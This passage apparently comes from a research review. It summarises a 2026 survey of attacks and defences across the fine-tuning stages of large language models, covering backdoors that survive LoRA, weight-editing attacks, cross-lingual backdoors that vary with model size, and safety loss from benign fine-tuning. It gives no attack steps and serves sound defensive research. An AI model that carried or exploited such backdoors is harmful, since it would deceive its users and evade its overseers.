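*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks and defences, grouping them by whether they take place before, during or after fine-tuning, and tests some of them across stages. Defences built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another, which fits LoRA's failure to remove a backdoor that was there before training. How well a defence worked also depended on the model's architecture and earlier safety training.

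Larger or newer models were not consistently easier or harder to attack. Attacks that edit weights directly worked on earlier models but were much less effective on recent open ones. Backdoors that transfer between languages reportedly worked almost perfectly on larger models but failed completely on the models with 1 to 4 billion parameters that Li and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken a model's safety training, even without an attacker. None of these results concerns a clean-label attack on a prompt-based classifier, so they don't show whether LoRA would stop a template trigger in a recent model.
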